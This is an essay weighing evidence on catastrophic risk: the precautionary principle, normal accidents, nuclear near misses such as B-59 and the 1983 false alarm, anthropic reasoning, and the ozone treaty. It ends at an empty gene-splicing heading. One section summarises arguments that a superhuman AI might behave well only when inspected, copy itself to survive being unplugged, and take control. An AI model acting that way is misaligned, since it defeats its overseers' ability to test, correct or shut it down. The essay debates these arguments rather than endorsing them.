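The rule is about what to do, not what to believe. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, illustrates the difference with a doctor treating acne. One drug will relieve the acne without curing it, while another has a 90% chance of curing it and a 10% chance of killing the patient. The doctor should choose the first drug, even though the second would probably turn out better.

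Rendall gives a similar calculation for fire insurance. A homeowner has two advisers, one who puts the yearly chance of a fire at 1 in 10,000 and one who puts it at 1 in 1,000. The homeowner is 60% confident in the first adviser and 40% confident in the second, which gives an overall chance of 4.6 in 10,000. If the homeowner values the payout at $500,000, the policy is worth $230 a year, so it is a good buy at $200. On the first adviser's figure alone, it would be worth only $50. Someone with a low P(doom) can support strong precautions for the same reason, but this reasoning is not grounds for raising the P(doom) itself.

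The rule can be used to forbid anything. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this objection to the precautionary principle, which scholars often trace to Jonas and which says that regulators should restrict an activity even without proof that it is likely to do significant harm. Sunstein argued that in its strong form the principle "leads in no direction at all", because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. Rendall repeats the philosopher Neil Manson's example, in which cuts to greenhouse gas emissions cause a depression, the depression brings militarists to power, and the militarists start a nuclear war. One could equally prophesy that humanity will die of a plague because it banned the AI that would have found the cure. The rule would then forbid both building AI and banning it.

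Jonas tried to prevent this by giving priority only to "well-grounded" possibilities of disaster, not to "mere fearful fantasies". Rendall adds that the loss of humanity must count as enormous but finite. If it were infinite, every action with any chance of causing it would have an infinite expected loss, so we could not choose among them. With a finite loss, we can compare actions by how likely they are to cause it. Cutting emissions might conceivably end in ruin, but scientists understand how high emissions could do so and have good evidence that they are the greater danger. The economist Olivier Godard (2006), in *Le principe de précaution n'est pas un catastrophisme*, likewise warns against looking only at the possible damage and giving equal weight to every unrefuted hypothesis.

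These limits keep the rule from being absurd, but they also make it much less useful in a dispute about AI. Pinker regards most stories of AI doom as fantasies, while many AI researchers regard the danger as well grounded. People have to settle that question before they can apply Jonas's rule, so they can't use the rule to settle it.

### Why AI might be a special case

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argue that the fear of AI is well grounded. They welcome most other new technologies, so they don't need to dispute the optimists' account of steam boilers. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, part of the book's online supplement, they say that AI smarter than humans is a special case because it can think for itself, plan its escape and build still more powerful technology.

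Each of these abilities would interfere with the way people usually gain control of a technology. An AI that could plan might, unlike a faulty boiler, behave better when inspected and so pass every test until it was too late to stop it. Operators can shut down a failing reactor, but an AI that had copied itself onto other computers would keep running after its owners unplugged the original. If it could design better machines, people might soon face a system far more capable than the one they had tested.

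Yudkowsky and Soares argue that researchers will probably eventually build AI far smarter than any human, and that current methods give people very little say over what future it will steer towards. It could steer towards many different futures, they argue, and most of them are bad for humans. They compare the hope of a good outcome to a prediction that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. That outcome is too specific to expect unless something powerful is aiming for it, even though a writer could invent hundreds of stories that end that way.

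The exception at the end of that argument gives optimists their best reply. Runways cover a tiny fraction of the places where an airliner could come down, but airliners nearly always land on them because pilots steer them there. AI companies also steer, by training their models towards behaviour that people want rather than picking goals at random from all the possible ones. So the number of bad futures proves little, and the case depends on whether current training methods give people as little control as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. They can answer that training rewards an AI for behaving well while people watch, which an AI able to plan could do whatever its goals were. That is a serious worry, but experiments on actual models are better evidence about it than arguments about whales.

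Optimists can also hope for a warning, since an AI clever enough to attempt an escape may arrive well before one clever enough to succeed. People would get no second attempt at managing AI only if the first AI that tried to take control could also keep it, either because it was already strong enough or because it had waited until it was.

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that humanity can halt AI development, and that with a lot more time it could learn to build superintelligence safely. In the terms of *AI Survival Stories*, they place their hopes in a ban and expect disaster if people keep building AI without one.

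### Charles Perrow's normal accidents

An AI could cause a disaster without plotting anything. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents even if every part is ordinary and everyone involved is careful. He developed the theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, and set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984).

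Perrow blamed a combination of two features. In a system with "interactive complexity", small failures interact in ways designers did not plan and operators can't immediately understand. A system with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts and about 166 million groups of three, so engineers could test every part and every pair and still miss the combination that causes an accident. In a system with "tight coupling", each step follows so quickly and unavoidably from the last that nobody has time to intervene. The encyclopedia entry *Normal Accidents* explains that two or more unexpected failures do not produce a normal accident if people have time to solve the problem before it becomes critical.

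Jason Collins's *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents* recounts one of Perrow's examples, in which a fire involving a coffee maker on an airliner was followed by a series of failures that nobody installing a coffee maker would have planned for. The crew put the fire out, but it reignited twice during the descent and landing. They could not dump fuel, so they had to land at night with the plane 21,000 pounds overweight. The landing flaps, the reverse thrust and the system that stops the wheels from skidding were not working. The brakes caught fire under the strain and failed, and the plane ran off the end of the runway before the passengers and crew could get out.

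Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, not because they happen often. *Book Review* quotes the comparison "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once."

Perrow also doubted the usual remedy of adding more alarms and safeguards, because each one adds parts that can interact with the rest of the system. Princeton University Press's summary of his book, *Normal Accidents*, gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the 1986 meltdown. Chernobyl, the chemical leak at Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger all happened after the book came out, and MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000) says they bore out his warnings.

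They support Perrow more as a guide to how systems fail than as a forecaster. His theory gives no accident rate, so forty safe years at a plant would not refute it. A plant with a constant 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious accident each year has a 96% chance of getting through forty years without one. An "inevitable" accident could therefore be due next month or long after the plant has closed, and the theory doesn't provide the timing needed to forecast a catastrophe.

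The main rival to Perrow's theory is more hopeful. From the 1980s, Berkeley researchers including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do complex and dangerous work with remarkably few serious accidents. Staff in these organisations train constantly, check one another's work, report their own mistakes and let whoever knows most about a problem take charge of it. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a notice on an American patient-safety website, says that writers on health care cite the Berkeley theory more often than Perrow's, which it calls the more pessimistic view.

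Aircraft carriers are good evidence that organisations can manage complexity, which counts against the claim that serious accidents are inevitable in practice. But their crews became reliable by launching and landing aircraft thousands of times and learning from near misses and from crashes that the ship survived. This kind of reliability is hard to build when the first serious failure may leave no chance to try again. The political scientist Scott Sagan examined this difficulty when he tested normal accident theory and high reliability theory on American nuclear weapons.

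## Nuclear weapons: good management or good luck

Nobody has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since August 9, 1945, when an American bomber destroyed much of Nagasaki. Optimists count the 81 years since then as their best example of people learning to live with a terrible invention. Pessimists think people repeatedly took a bad risk and were lucky. Both sides give the case unusual weight because nuclear weapons are the clearest example so far of a human invention that could have killed a large share of humanity within days.

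### Predictions of a war that did not come

In December 1960 the British novelist and physicist C. P. Snow warned the American Association for the Advancement of Science about what would happen unless governments agreed to restrict nuclear weapons. He said it was certain that the arms race would speed up, that China and several other states would have bombs within six years, and that some of those bombs would go off within ten.

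China tested a bomb in 1964, well within the six years Snow had given, but nobody used one in war during the 1960s. Whether this refutes Snow depends on how one reads his condition. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing above ground, so he could say that governments had partly taken his advice. But the arms race continued, and the world's stock of warheads nearly doubled over the decade, so the danger he described mostly came about without the nuclear use he was sure would follow.

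In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, one of the most influential scholars of international relations, wrote that the world was heading for a strategic nuclear war and added, "I do not believe that anything can be done to prevent it." The political scientist John Mueller quotes this and several other predictions in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026). After the First World War, a British prime minister expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation. After the Second, the historian Arnold Toynbee thought a still worse war was coming, and the diplomat Joseph Grew thought war with the Soviet Union was as certain as anything could be. In 1982 Jonathan Schell argued in his best-seller *The Fate of the Earth* that humanity must either abolish nuclear weapons soon or die out.

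In his essay, published ten days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Mueller treats the fear of AI as the latest in this series. He points out that the international system Morgenthau thought too unstable to last proved quite stable. The Cold War then ended with hardly a shot fired, as did the disputes behind it, including the Soviet occupation of eastern Europe and the division of Germany.

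Mueller's list is good evidence that intelligent people can feel sure of a disaster that never happens. It is much weaker evidence about how likely the disaster was, because Mueller chose forecasts that had failed. One could as easily collect failed reassurances, such as the British journalist H. N. Brailsford's statement in the spring of 1914 that he expected no more wars among the great powers. The fact that the disaster on Mueller's list didn't happen also refutes only forecasters who were close to certain that it would.

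Mueller does not give much credit to the people who managed the weapons either. In *Atomic Obsession* (2010) he argued that the bomb had made little difference to history, because leaders who remembered the Second World War did not want to start a third with weapons of any kind. If he is right, the danger was always small, and getting through the 81 years took neither great skill nor great luck. This view fits poorly with a *New York Times* editorial that he quotes with approval, which credits society with the ability to restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to".

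### What optimists credit

Most optimists begin with deterrence. Once both superpowers had enough weapons to retaliate after being attacked, neither could start a nuclear war without expecting to be destroyed in it. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the two countries set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow, because messages during the crisis had taken hours.

The test ban of 1963 resembles the story of the steam boiler. Nuclear tests in the open air spread radioactive fallout, and researchers in St Louis found one of its products, strontium-90, building up in children's baby teeth. Parents protested, and three governments moved their tests underground. (France and China did not sign, and went on testing in the open air until 1974 and 1980.)

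Nuclear weapons also spread to far fewer countries than people feared. In March 1963 President Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear states. More than sixty years later, there are only nine. Most countries promised never to acquire the bomb under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. South Africa built six bombs and took them apart, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the warheads they inherited from the Soviet Union. The world's total fell from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000, though New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026.

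These are real achievements, and a forecaster in 1960 who left them out would have been too gloomy. But fallout was a slow harm that people could measure and survive, so the test ban shows governments handling the easier part of the problem. Deterrence deals with the harder part only if war has to start with a deliberate choice. It does little about a false warning or a captain who wrongly believes the war has already started. It can make such mistakes more dangerous, because a threat to retaliate is convincing only if the weapons are ready to fire.

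### Submarine B-59

On October 1, 1962, four Soviet diesel submarines left the Arctic for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. The US Navy did not know about the torpedoes. According to the National Security Archive (2012), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, the captains had oral instructions to use them if an American attack breached the submarine's hull.

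By October 27, American ships had surrounded B-59, one of the four submarines, and were dropping practice depth charges to signal it to surface. Washington had explained the signal to Moscow three days earlier. The Soviet commanders later said the message never reached them, but according to Peace News, B-59 did receive it.

The best-known account comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team on board. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, he describes a nearly flat battery, heat of 45 to 50°C, and men fainting one after another in the bad air. He says each explosion felt like a sledgehammer hitting a metal barrel with the crew inside. After about four hours the captain, Valentin Savitsky, who could not reach Moscow, lost his temper. He ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready and shouted that the war might already have started.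 Then he talked to Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, and to the political officer, and decided to surface.

Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, said the crisis came later, after B-59 had surfaced. In his version, recounted by the National Security Archive (2022), American aircraft flew over at night with searchlights on and guns firing, and Savitsky, dazzled, thought they were attacking. He called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so he could not get below quickly. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called him back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

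Both could be true. The historian Serhii Plokhy's *Nuclear Folly* draws on the memories of two other officers aboard. According to Peace News's summary, they said Savitsky gave the order twice, first under water and then on the surface. Arkhipov confirmed much less. At a Moscow conference in 1997, he described low-flying planes and more than 300 shells, and said that a commander *could* have dived and then acted as if at war. He did not mention helping to prevent this. The report the commanders drafted in December 1962 left out the incident, and Russia still keeps other records of the voyage secret. In a popular version that does not match Orlov's recollections, which mention no vote, three officers voted and only Arkhipov opposed firing. Arms Control Wonk (2010) repeated this version with a caution about oral histories.

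Savitsky probably ordered the torpedo readied at least once, but nobody knows how close he came to firing it or how Kennedy would have responded if it had destroyed a fleet. The historian Svetlana Savranskaya (2005) concluded in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* that bad communications and failing equipment might have led the Soviet commanders to consider using nuclear weapons more than once.

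An optimist can say that this was good management, because the navy had put a calm senior officer beside a captain under strain. But Arkhipov could be on only one of the four boats, and in Ketov's version he had time to act because a man with a signalling lamp was in the way.

### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a siren went off in an early-warning centre near Moscow. A new satellite system was reporting that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was in command, had to tell his superiors whether he thought the attack was real.

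Stanislav Petrov had been trained to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack. He also had no confirmation from radar or telescopes (Korducki, 2025, *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*). He reported a false alarm without knowing that it was one.

In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) worked out what had probably happened. The satellite viewed the American missile fields from a very low angle, which its designers had chosen so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. That night, close to the autumn equinox, the sun, a missile base in Montana and the satellite lined up. High clouds over the base reflected sunlight straight into the satellite's infrared sensors, where it looked like the flame of a rocket. An angle chosen to prevent false alarms had helped to cause one, in an event close to what Charles Perrow called a normal accident.

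Petrov later became famous as the man who saved the world, but Pavel Podvig, who wrote that analysis with two others, doubts that he did. "Nobody would've pressed the button", he told Korducki. Petrov sat several levels below anyone who could order a launch, and the alert went up the chain automatically, whatever he thought. Before any launch, the leadership would have had to issue a preliminary command that only made a launch order possible, and would then have waited for evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. False alarms were fairly common, and officers had procedures for checking them. Podvig still admires Petrov for having the nerve to contradict a system his superiors were very proud of.

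In 2000 Podvig and his co-authors had been less reassuring, writing that the arrangements for authorising a launch at the time were unclear and calling the incident "all but disastrous". In the later account, Petrov was one check among several, which makes the incident less frightening and better evidence for the optimists. But that reassurance depends on frightened leaders following the procedure, in a year when some of them thought a NATO exercise might be cover for an invasion.

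The aftermath also supports both sides. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently dedicated a satellite over the Atlantic to watching the same fields from a second angle, so that the sun could not blind both at once. This was successful learning by trial and error. But Petrov believed that the investigators had tried to blame him rather than admit that the military had rushed a faulty system into service.

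American computers also gave false warnings in 1979 and 1980. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* traces the warnings to computer tests and worn-out chips, and describes bomber and missile crews going on alert in response.

A long list of near misses does not by itself show that war was close, since something prevented war each time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were ten serious alarms. If each had a 5% chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all ten was about 60%, but if each had a 30% chance, it was less than 3%. Anyone who believes that the alarms were both frequent and extremely dangerous therefore also has to believe that the world was very lucky.

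### Scott Sagan's test

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan used American military records to compare Perrow's theory with the Berkeley researchers' account of high-reliability organisations. He first worked out where the two would differ.

| Question | High-reliability theory | Normal accidents theory |
|---|---|---|
| Do leaders put safety first? | They can, and the organisation follows | Safety competes with other goals, such as readiness for war |
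| Do backups help? | Yes, they make a reliable system from unreliable parts | They also add complexity and can hide faults |
| Do training and discipline protect people? | Yes, crews learn to handle surprises | Crews cannot rehearse what nobody has imagined, and loyalty encourages secrecy |
| Do organisations learn from mistakes? | Yes, by trial and error | Poorly, because causes are unclear and people avoid blame |

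The evidence seemed to favor high-reliability theory, since the United States had handled tens of thousands of warheads for decades without an accidental nuclear explosion. Sagan examined the events behind that record.

One of his cases comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On the night of October 25, 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring error made the alarm sound the signal for fighters armed with nuclear missiles to take off. The pilots believed that war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

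In another case, the Air Force worried that it might lose contact with its radar station at Thule, in Greenland, and that commanders would be unable to tell a broken cable from a Soviet attack. As a backup, it kept a nuclear-armed bomber circling nearby to check on the station. In January 1968 a fire broke out on board, and the plane crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base. The conventional explosives in its four bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. Sagan pointed out that if the plane had hit the station and set off a nuclear explosion, commanders would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, just as they expected to in an attack. Planners had not considered this possibility when they arranged the flights.

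Sagan also found that people often hid or explained away such incidents, which left their superiors little to learn from. He concluded, to his own discomfort, that the evidence favoured Perrow.

On almost every row of the table, Sagan found these organisations behaving as Perrow would have predicted, including where the Air Force was sure it had been careful. His findings are weaker evidence of how likely a war was, because he had no way to turn incidents into a probability, and several of them ended when an ordinary precaution worked. Todd La Porte of the Berkeley group replied in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that he and his colleagues had studied how a few organisations keep failures rare, and had never promised that any could avoid them altogether. On that reading, the theories differ less than the table suggests.

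### Whether more nuclear states would be safer

If deterrence explains the long peace, it might work for other countries too. Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international relations, argued in a 1981 paper subtitled *More May Be Better* that the slow spread of nuclear weapons would make wars rarer. He reasoned that in a conventional war, a government can hope to win with few losses and miscalculate, but when nuclear weapons are involved, even a poor or reckless government can see that this hope is unreasonable. In his view, a few bombs that might survive an attack are enough to deter a rival, because it could not be sure of destroying them all.

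Sagan answered Waltz in a book they wrote together, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Waltz had treated each state as a single cautious decision-maker, but Sagan argued that the people who hold the weapons are soldiers in large organisations with their own habits and interests. Officers may favour attacking an enemy before it gets stronger. They may also leave missiles where an enemy could easily destroy them, which tempts both sides to fire first. And they will have accidents, probably more in new nuclear states with little money and close neighbours.

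India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and fought a war in the Kargil district of Kashmir the following year. Sagan concluded that nuclear weapons had not prevented war, and that Pakistan's army had planned a reckless operation under their protection, while Waltz concluded that they had kept the war small. Both could explain a limited war, so Kargil could hardly settle their disagreement. A large war would have been strong evidence against Waltz's view, so its absence supports him slightly.

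This debate is a problem for optimists who credit deterrence and the Non-Proliferation Treaty equally. If deterrence is as reliable as Waltz believed, keeping the number of nuclear states low achieved little. Kennedy thought keeping the number low was essential, and if he was right, deterrence is too unreliable for twenty countries to depend on.

### Luck as an explanation

Some of the people in charge during the Cuban missile crisis gave luck much of the credit for how it ended. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who advised Kennedy, called the outcome "plain dumb luck". Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said much the same forty years later.

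The French political scientist Benoît Pelopidas thinks scholars and officials have not taken lucky escapes from nuclear disaster seriously enough. In *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017), he argues that people who know a crisis ended well tend to assume that somebody was controlling it. By luck, he means that disaster was avoided for reasons outside the system of control, or even because that system broke down, so a lucky escape provides no method for avoiding the next disaster.

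His definition separates events that are usually lumped together as luck. The signals officer getting stuck on B-59 was luck, while the second satellite was management. Petrov's case is somewhere between the two, because the Soviet military had put an officer there to judge whether warnings were real, but nothing guaranteed that the officer on duty would distrust the machine. The definition cannshow how much of the 81 years depended on luck, because that requires knowing what would have happened if the stairway on B-59 had been clear.

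### What 81 years can show

The higher the yearly risk of nuclear war has been, the more surprising it is that 81 years have passed without one. If the risk had been 1% every year, the chance of getting through all 81 years without a nuclear war would be 0.99 to the 81st power, or about 44%. At 2% a year it would be about 20%, at 3% about 8.5%, and at 10% about 1 in 5,000.

The record therefore rules out the risks that Snow and Morgenthau seem to have had in mind. It does not rule out a risk of 1% or 2% a year, which is still dangerous. At 1% a year, the chance of a nuclear war within the next 81 years is 56%. Under Laplace's rule, 81 years without a nuclear war imply a 1 in 83 (1.2%) chance of one in the coming year, and only about an even chance of avoiding one for another 81 years.

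How much 81 years without nuclear war should change someone's mind depends on their starting view. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of nuclear war is 0.1% a year under good management and 2% a year under good luck. The chance of 81 years without one would then be 92% under good management and about 20% under good luck. Someone who started out thinking the two explanations equally likely should now be about 83% confident in good management, a substantial shift towards the optimists. But their overall estimate of the risk should still be about 0.4% a year, and roughly four-fifths of that comes from the 17% chance that the world was merely lucky. Someone who started out 90% sure of luck should still think it the more likely explanation, at about 65%.

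This all assumes that the risk was the same every year, but it varied. Until 1949 only one country had the bomb. According to his aide Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If he was right, those two weeks carried more risk than thirty ordinary years at 1%, and future risk depends mainly on how often such crises occur. A nuclear war would also not necessarily be a catastrophe in the sense of killing a large share of humanity. A single nuclear torpedo used at sea would have ended the record just as ten thousand warheads would have.

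### The anthropic shadow

Another reason to distrust a clean record is that if a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to look back. Anyone who does look back is therefore bound to find that humanity survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes people underestimate the dangers that could have wiped them out. They write mainly about natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions, but they list nuclear war among the threats to humanity's existence.

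Ćirković and colleagues give an example in which a huge eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 such planets, 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 50 of those. Of the 550 planets that still have people, only 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true chance is therefore 5.5 times the rate that the surviving populations would find in their histories. The error grows with the deadliness of the event, and for events that nobody could survive, the paper says that people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history.

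The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but disagrees with the conclusion. The example assumes that eruptions are common, whereas historians are trying to find out whether they are, and humanity's survival is evidence about that too. Over twenty such periods, humanity would have about an 18% chance of surviving if eruptions had a 9% chance each time, but only about 6 chances in a million if they had a 50% chance. Long survival is therefore evidence that eruptions are rare. Thomas shows that this exactly offsets the effect that worried Ćirković and colleagues, so the observed frequency is a good guide if the record is long enough. He says that ignoring the evidence from survival is a form of base-rate neglect, like reading a medical test without asking how common the disease is.

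The shadow is persuasive because it resembles ordinary survivorship bias. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, the fact that none has died of a heart attack is not evidence for the diet, because the researcher picked people who were still alive. But if the researcher had picked ten young people at random and all of them had reached a hundred, that would be good evidence for the diet. Thomas objects to assuming, without argument, that humanity is like the first group.

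Thomas also imagines a Martian, Jill, who would exist whatever happened on Earth. Jill could have discovered that the Earth was dead but finds that it is not, so surely she may conclude that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack, on Earth, knows everything about the Earth's history that Jill knows, and differs only in that he could not have found the Earth dead. Thomas holds that people should reason from the evidence they have, whether or not they could have had any other.

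Thomas admits that his argument depends on a question philosophers dispute. When a disaster changes how many people will ever live, they disagree about whether to match one's credence to the known chances before or after taking into account which person one is. Thomas chooses to trust the known chances and set the odder puzzles aside. This seems sensible, since otherwise people could not safely reason about a coin toss without first working out its effect on the future population.

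For nuclear war, the disagreement matters less than it seems, because even a very large war would probably leave some people alive to record it. If humanity had a 90% chance of surviving a war, the formula in *Anthropic Shadow* would make a true 50% risk of war look like 47%. That difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty from having only 81 years of data.

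## Ozone, gene splicing and leaded petrol: how control was achieved or delayed

Arguments about nuclear luck are hard to settle because the disaster has not happened but is still possible. Three other inventions have more complete histories. Chemists warned in 1974 that the gas in spray cans might damage the ozone layer, and governments agreed to limit it thirteen years later. Biologists began to worry about some gene-splicing experiments and paused them about a year later. Doctors warned against lead in petrol in the 1920s, and some drivers were still using leaded petrol in 2021. A forecaster who expects the next danger to resemble gene splicing will give a much lower chance of disaster than one who expects it to resemble leaded petrol.

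### Ozone: a warning before any visible damage

Around 1930 a team under Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as coolants for refrigerators. Older coolants could poison people if they leaked. CFCs do not burn and hardly react with anything, so manufacturers later used them in spray cans, foam and cleaning fluids too.

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland explained in the journal *Nature* why the stability of CFCs was dangerous. Nothing in the lower air breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone, passes it to a loose oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules in this way. Ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that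 causes sunburn, skin cancer and cataracts.

Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone, and producers used this to argue against early regulation. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, wanted more research before any rules, although it promised in 1975 to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. The first controls still came quickly. Morris (2021), in *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle*, credits the lawyer Alan Miller with a petition that compelled the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to act "long before the ozone depletion science was certain". In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. Manufacturers could switch to propane, butane or a simple pump, often at lower cost.

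Progress then stopped for several years. Refrigerators, air conditioners and electronics factories still used CFCs and had no ready substitute, and DuPont wound down its search for one. The best available forecasts also became more reassuring. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences expected CFCs eventually to destroy about 16% of the world's ozone, but by 1984 its estimate was 2% to 4%.

In May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted this, because nobody had realised how fast chlorine destroys ozone on the surfaces of icy clouds. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* (Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara, 2020) describes the threat as "far worse than forecast". Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel prize with Molina and Rowland,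 said in his Nobel lecture that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. If industry had happened to use bromine instead of chlorine in its products, he said, the hole would have covered the whole world all year round during the 1970s, before anyone was ready to understand it.

On September 16, 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet settled what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and the flights that produced the decisive measurements were still under way. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere too. Earlier that month DuPont had told three American senators that it saw no reason to stop making CFCs, but within days of the report it announced that it would stop.

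DuPont had other reasons to change its mind. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it had resumed developing substitutes in 1986. Under American rules alone, it would have lost customers to foreign rivals, whereas a worldwide limit would create a market for new and more expensive chemicals. Competition encouraged the largest producer to support a rule in this case because the rule applied to everyone, whereas pessimists fear that competition pushes companies into danger.

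The original limits in the 1987 treaty would not have been enough. CFC-12, one of the most common of the gases, lasts about a century in the air, so more than half of what escaped in 1987 will still be there in 2047. Harry Slaper and colleagues calculated in 1996 that skin cancer would have doubled by 2100 under those limits and quadrupled with no limits. Governments avoided this by tightening the treaty in 1990 and 1992, as its regular scientific reviews allowed. Rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996, and the rest of the world followed by 2010, with help from a fund that paid poorer countries to switch. Even under the 1992 limits, Slaper and colleagues expected skin cancer to peak around 2060 at almost 10% above its normal level, so much of the harm from the years before control has yet to appear.

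Scholars disagree about whether the ozone response was fast. Mégie (2006) considers it slow because the issue emerged in the early 1970s and international rules came only in the mid-1980s. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (2021) calls the response "immediate" in its subtitle. Thirteen years is quick compared with the decades that most environmental treaties take, but slow compared with how fast the ozone was disappearing over Antarctica. The ozone layer survived the delay partly because industry had chosen chlorine.

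### The world without a treaty

Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world in which nobody regulated CFCs and similar chemicals, and production grew by 3% a year. By 2020 this world had lost 17% of the ozone it had in 1980, and by 2065 it had lost 67%. Ozone over the poles was depleted all year round. In the lower stratosphere over the tropics, ozone stayed level until about 2053 and then fell almost to zero within five years, because the air had become cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. By 2060, the skin-burning strength of summer sunlight in the northern mid-latitudes had more than doubled.

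The simulation is good evidence of the treaty's value compared with ninety years of inaction, but it would not have been a sensible forecast in 1974. It assumes that production grows 3% a year, reaching about ten times its 1987 level by 2065. People would have had to keep expanding production for decades while the sunlight grew harsher and skin cancers multiplied. Forecasting that repeats the mistake of scaling up the boiler deaths of the 1840s. A fairer comparison would be with a treaty that came fifteen years late, which would have led to much less damage than the simulation shows. The tropics are the exception, because people there would have seen no change in the lower stratosphere for most of a century. They would then have had five years to respond to a collapse, with the chlorine already in the air.

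Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cite a United Nations estimate that action on CFCs prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. Richard Stolarski, one of the scientists who ran the simulation, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the treaty to work so well and had been naive about the politics.

The ozone layer is still a long way from recovery. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, gives the dates from the international assessment of 2022. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. That assessment is the latest to appear in full, and NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) puts the release of its successor's main report at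 the end of 2026. (NOAA is the American agency for the oceans and atmosphere.)

Forecast dates have moved before. In 2006, scientists expected ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine to fall back to the 1980 level by 2049, but by 2022 they expected this in 2066, according to the University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery*. Part of the 17-year change came from better estimates of how long the gases last, and part from unexpected emissions.

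Some of those emissions were illegal. In 2018 scientists monitoring the air reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, although production should have stopped in 2010. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions dropped after the government cracked down. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* estimates that continued emissions of 67,000 tonnes a year would have delayed recovery by well over a decade. The treaty worked as its designers hoped, since outsiders could detect cheating from a distance and had time to correct it.

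A legal source of ozone-destroying chemicals may be harder to deal with. The treaty does not restrict their use as ingredients for other products, because experts in the 1990s thought that only 0.5% would leak and that this use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, put the leakage at about 3.6% and found that reported use as ingredients rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024. Some of the growth comes from making the substitutes for earlier substitutes. If nothing changes, they expect chlorine and bromine in the mid-latitudes to fall to their 1980 level in 2073 instead of 2066, a modest delay for a problem this size.

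### The pause on gene splicing

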